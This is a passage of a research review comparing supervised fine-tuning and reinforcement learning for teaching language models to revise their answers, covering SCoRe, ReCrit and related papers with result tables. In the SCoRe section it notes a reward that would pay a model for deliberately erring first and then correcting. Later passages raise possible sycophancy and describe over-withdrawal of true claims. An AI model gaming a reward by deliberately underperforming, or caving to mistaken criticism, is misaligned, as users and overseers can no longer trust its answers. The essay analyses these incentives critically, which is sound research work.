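$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

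If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the wrong ones drop out of the right-hand side, leaving the SFT update on the model's own right answers. In practice, methods like GRPO subtract the group's average score, so if 2 of 8 answers are right, those two get a weight of 0.75 and the other six get −0.25. Subtracting the average makes the update for a given question less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. A first step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore changes the model in much the same way as a first step of RL. The two methods diverge later, as the model changes and SFT keeps training on the old model's answers.

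### Why ordinary RL also stopped revising

Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary two-turn RL also produced a model that didn't revise its answers, even though the model practised on its own current mistakes and failures counted against it. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but the accuracy gap between them didn't grow.

Their method, SCoRe, makes the shortcut of repeating the first answer less attractive in two stages. Stage one maximises

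$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y_2) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $y_2$ is the second answer and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's first answers have drifted from those of the original model. A large $\beta$ holds the first answers roughly where they were. The model can't earn much by answering better the first time, so it has to improve its second answers.

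Stage two trains both answers and adds a bonus to the second one's reward:

$$r(y_2) + \alpha\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big)$$

Here are the rewards with $\alpha = 2$, an arbitrary value chosen for illustration:

| First → second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

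A model that deliberately gets the first answer wrong and then corrects it earns a total of 3, while one that is right twice earns 2. Deliberate mistakes earn more in this way whenever $\alpha$ is above 1, the range the paper recommends. This incentive could affect training if the algorithm credits the first answer with the rewards that follow, but there is no sign that it did, since first answers were 60.0% accurate with and without the bonus.

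After both stages, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.0% of the 500 MATH problems right at first and 64.4% after revision. It corrected 29 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so this is much firmer evidence of selective revision than Pair-SFT's 27 corrections and 18 new errors. But SCoRe's first answers were already 7.6 points more accurate than Pair-SFT's, and its second answers were 10.2 points more accurate, so most of its lead doesn't come from revision.

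Revising answers also raised accuracy more than making extra attempts. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while taking 16 attempts and revising each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

Kumar and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version | First answers right | Second answers right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 points |
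| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 points |
| Without stage one | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 points |
| STaR instead of RL in stage two | 56.2% | 58.4% | 2.2 points |
| RL on first answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 points |

The last row shows that RL does little to improve revision when the reward doesn't measure it. This version had the most accurate first answers in the table but lost accuracy when it revised them.

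The STaR row comes closest to testing SFT against RL, because both start from the same stage-one model. Kumar and colleagues compare it with full SCoRe and conclude that on-policy samples are especially important for self-correction. But full SCoRe also has the bonus, which STaR can't use because it only keeps or discards examples. It is fairer to compare STaR with RL without the bonus. RL's net gain is then 2.6 points and STaR's is 2.2, a difference of two problems out of 500. The first and second answers were both about 4 points more accurate with RL, so it was the better training method overall, but not clearly a better way to teach revision.

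I wouldn't rely heavily on the smaller gaps, because about 36 answers changed between right and wrong, and a different sample of problems could easily move a net gain by a point. The STaR version also isn't purely supervised, since stage one used RL to separate the two answers.

A simpler way to close the shortcut is to tell the model when it's wrong. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, with between one and five attempts at each problem. A conversation continued only after a wrong answer, so repeating that answer could never earn the reward for a right one. Ordinary RL was then enough to teach the model to fix some of its errors. A second attempt raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 45.6% to 52.5%, so it fixed about 13% of its errors. When the same model was trained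 with single-turn RL, a second attempt raised accuracy from 42.3% to 43.2%, fixing less than 2% of errors.

Chung and colleagues suggest that SCoRe needed its careful two-stage design because its model is never told whether its first answer is correct. That seems right, and it applies to SFT too, since *Self-Distillation Zero* got its 5-point gain from revision with this information in the input. But they ran no supervised baseline, and their model never had to revise a correct answer, so it had no chance to make one wrong.

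### Rewarding the change between answers

ReCrit, the RL method that Xu and colleagues propose, puts the four transitions directly into the reward:

| First → second answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1.0 |
| Right → right | +0.6 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 |
| Right → wrong | −1.0 |

During training, the model receives the same three kinds of message as in the tests described above, and it can't do well just by following their tone.

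Xu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are averages over the three science tests, as percentages of all questions:

| Version | Corrections | Harmful changes | Net gain | Second answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.78 | 2.68 | 0.11 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.89 | 3.72 | 0.17 | 45.03 |
| Reward for transitions | 7.54 | 3.33 | 4.21 | 50.12 |
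| With calibrated weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 5.10 | 51.24 |
| With more emphasis on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 6.43 | 53.00 |
| With the finalization module | 13.54 | 4.58 | 8.97 | 55.59 |

The RL version that rewarded final answers changed more wrong answers to right ones and more right answers to wrong ones, with almost no net gain, much like the stronger SFT variants in the same paper. RL alone evidently did not stop the model from switching answers indiscriminately.

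The last row isn't directly comparable with the baselines because it includes a finalization module, which they lack. The module is a separate model of the same size, trained with SFT, that reads the question and the answers so far, reasons briefly and picks the final option. Xu and colleagues describe it as a way to make the output consistent, but it raised corrections by two thirds and nearly tripled harmful changes, so it must often choose a different answer. Without the module, ReCrit's lead is smaller but still clear. Its second answers are 53.0% accurate, compared with 47.1% for SFT, 47.4% for GRPO and 48.9% for a version of GRPO that also trains with written critiques.

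It isn't obvious why rewarding transitions should help so much. A right second answer gets 1.6 more reward than a wrong one if the first answer was right, and 1.1 more if the first was wrong. The best second answer is therefore a right one in both cases, as it is when only the final answer counts. The same is true of SCoRe's bonus, which multiplies the value of a right second answer by $1 + \alpha$ whether the first was right or wrong. Neither reward adds information about which second answer is best, but both change how strongly training pushes towards it and how the rewards for conversations with different first answers compare.

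That comparison matters because the algorithm learns from differences in reward within a group. If four conversations about the same question all end with the right answer, a reward for final answers scores them equally and the model learns nothing from them. If two of the four began with a wrong answer, ReCrit gives those two 1.0 and the others 0.6, so training favours the corrections. Xu and colleagues found that rewards varied more within groups under ReCrit, and they credit this for its success. But in this example, training also makes the two conversations that kept a right answer slightly less likely, which is undesirable. Rewarding only final answers, but with larger groups or a higher learning rate, would help show whether ReCrit works because it rewards transitions or just because it strengthens the training signal.

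The SFT baseline in this comparison is single-turn, so the experiment can't say what SFT would have achieved with the same conversations.

### Giving SFT the same conversations

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). They turned 2,000 competition mathematics problems into dialogues between a teacher and a student, Gemma 3 12B. For SFT, they collected the dialogues once and trained on the student's turns in the successful ones. For RL, the student kept holding new dialogues of up to four turns and earned a reward for solving the problem, with more for solving it sooner. They also trained single-turn versions with each method.

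One of their tests reveals a mathematics problem piece by piece over several messages, as a user might who forgot to mention something. The untrained model solved 62.7% of these problems. After training, the scores were:

| | Trained on single answers | Trained on dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.3% | 67.1% |
| RL | 63.7% | 69.9% |

SFT and RL gave almost the same results when the training data consisted of single answers. Training on dialogues instead added 3.8 points under SFT and 6.2 under RL. SFT on dialogues produced 4.4 of the 7.2 points that separate the untrained model from the best one, so most of the improvement came from the data. Better math ability can't explain much of it, because all five versions of the model scored between 92.0% and 94.4% when given the whole problem at once.

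RL's remaining advantage over SFT on dialogues is 2.8 points, but given the published error margins, which come from three training runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 points. The source of this advantage is also unclear, because RL had fresh dialogues and learned from failures, while SFT had one batch of old successes. Collecting new dialogues during SFT would have helped to separate these factors.

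Cook and colleagues report a larger lead for RL when the teacher gives hints on new competition problems, which is closer to the training task. Single-turn RL didn't catch up even with four times as many samples per problem. In the same setting, they also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after each of the teacher's messages. This probability showed no clear trend for the untrained model, but it rose steadily as hints accumulated for a model trained, apparently with SFT, on successful ten-turn dialogues. This is fairly direct evidence that supervised training made the model more responsive to the teacher's messages, although predicting a correct answer is easier than producing one.

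Much the same team scaled up the RL version in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026). They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics dialogues and then tested it with a teacher in other subjects:

| Test | Before training | Single-turn RL | RL on dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
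| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguistic puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

Single-turn RL barely changed the three scores. RL on dialogues raised all of them, though two thirds of the total improvement came from the linguistic puzzles. RL on dialogues also improved performance on most of ten other multi-turn tasks that had no teacher, including maze navigation, where success rose from 75.0% to 87.5%.

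This is good evidence that practice with feedback transfers to new subjects. It doesn't show that the practice has to be RL, because the only supervised baseline Klissarov and colleagues ran, on the smaller Gemma model, was trained on problems and solutions. They also trained a model to predict the teacher's critiques without access to the solution, which resembles SFT. At test time this model criticised and revised its own answers, and it did better that way than with a teacher who knew the solution.

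### What the reward leaves out

In these dialogues, the teacher has the solution and gives feedback only after a wrong answer. A student that always accepts criticism will therefore do well, but it gets no practice at keeping a right answer when the critic is mistaken. Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility that their training encourages sycophancy and leave it for future work.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) show how far RL can push a model in one direction when the reward covers only part of the task. They had Gemma 3 12B write long factual answers. *Probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, flagged claims that were probably false. The model could keep, withdraw or correct each flagged claim. Other probes estimated whether a withdrawal or correction had worked, and RL used their scores as the reward, with no reward for keeping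 a claim.

Before RL, the model kept 29–43% of the true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake, but afterwards it kept almost none. About one flag in eight was mistaken, so abandoning every flagged claim still reduced the number of false claims overall. A user who disputed true statements more often than the probes did would get much worse results.

The same paper includes an SFT control. The table shows the reduction in false claims, first when each correction goes into the text as the model writes, then when it is recorded separately and can't influence what comes next. The figures for the untrained and RL models are calculated from the published results that use one sampled correction per claim.

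| Training | Corrections in the text | Corrections recorded separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 6% |
| SFT | 39% | 10% |
| RL | 57% | 31% |

Supervised fine-tuning helped, but much less than reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data seems to have been reasonable, because the researchers apparently filtered out the failures. The number of training steps implies about 176,400 examples, almost exactly the number of successful corrections and withdrawals they had collected.

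However, RL involved far more training. SFT made two passes through its examples, while RL used nearly 12 million samples, more than 30 times as many. Prasad and colleagues say that matching this with SFT data would have cost too much. They also evaluated only one SFT run, after a higher learning rate had produced a model that sometimes wrote gibberish. RL had the practical advantage here because probes that needed little compute could score new attempts as the model made them, but the comparison doesn't show which method learns more from the same number of examples.

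### What RL has to start with

RL can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a model fixes 1 in 100 of its errors, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time. They then get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 20%, this happens only 17% of the time.

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a case like this in Korean. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B corrected mathematics solutions much less successfully in Korean than in English. The researchers ran RL on the original models and on copies first given a small amount of SFT. The SFT used up to 1,000 solutions, written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that include corrections and move gradually from English into Korean. It changed only about 100 neurons that are important for processing Korean.

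To test the models, they took 100 problems from each of two datasets that a model had got wrong and gave it the wrong solution. The table shows how many it recognised as wrong and corrected:

| Model and problems | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school | 4% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grade-school | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition | 10% | 70% |
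| Qwen3-8B, grade-school | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition | 29% | 68% |

RL alone did little for the two older models, but running SFT first made a very large difference. Qwen3-8B on grade-school problems is the exception. Kim and colleagues explain that this model can already solve most such problems, which is puzzling because the test consisted of problems it had failed.

The table doesn't include SFT without RL, so it can't show how much each stage contributed. On a separate set of students' mistakes, SFT alone raised the share of corrected solutions from 34.7% to 43.2% for Llama and from 39.3% to 55.4% for Qwen2.5. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model, SFT on the same examples raised the share to only 35.1% for Llama and 40.1% for Qwen2.5. As in many of these experiments, every test solution was wrong, so a model that objected to every solution would not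 have been penalized.

Cook and colleagues also used SFT to prepare a model for RL. Their student rarely asked the teacher questions, and it was slow to learn through RL that asking helps. They therefore replaced some of its failed attempts with useful questions and trained it on those dialogues before RL. The student kept asking questions after RL. On problems revealed piece by piece, it was more than five times as likely as the untrained model to ask for clarification, and it solved more competition problems than a model prepared without the added questions.

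These results complicate a broader claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. Models trained with RL handled the new rules much better than those trained with SFT, although RL worked only after some SFT had taught the models to answer in a usable format. Cook and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with their finding that RL generalises better.

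A reply from later in 2025, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributes much of the failure to training with the same fixed instructions. With more varied instructions, models trained with SFT also handled rule changes, and adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems. The dispute is about new rules rather than criticism, but failures to revise could also come from the training data rather than from SFT itself. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, SFT on dialogues with a teacher improved results in conversations where the other party only supplied missing details, so the model had learned something more general than the dialogues it was trained on.
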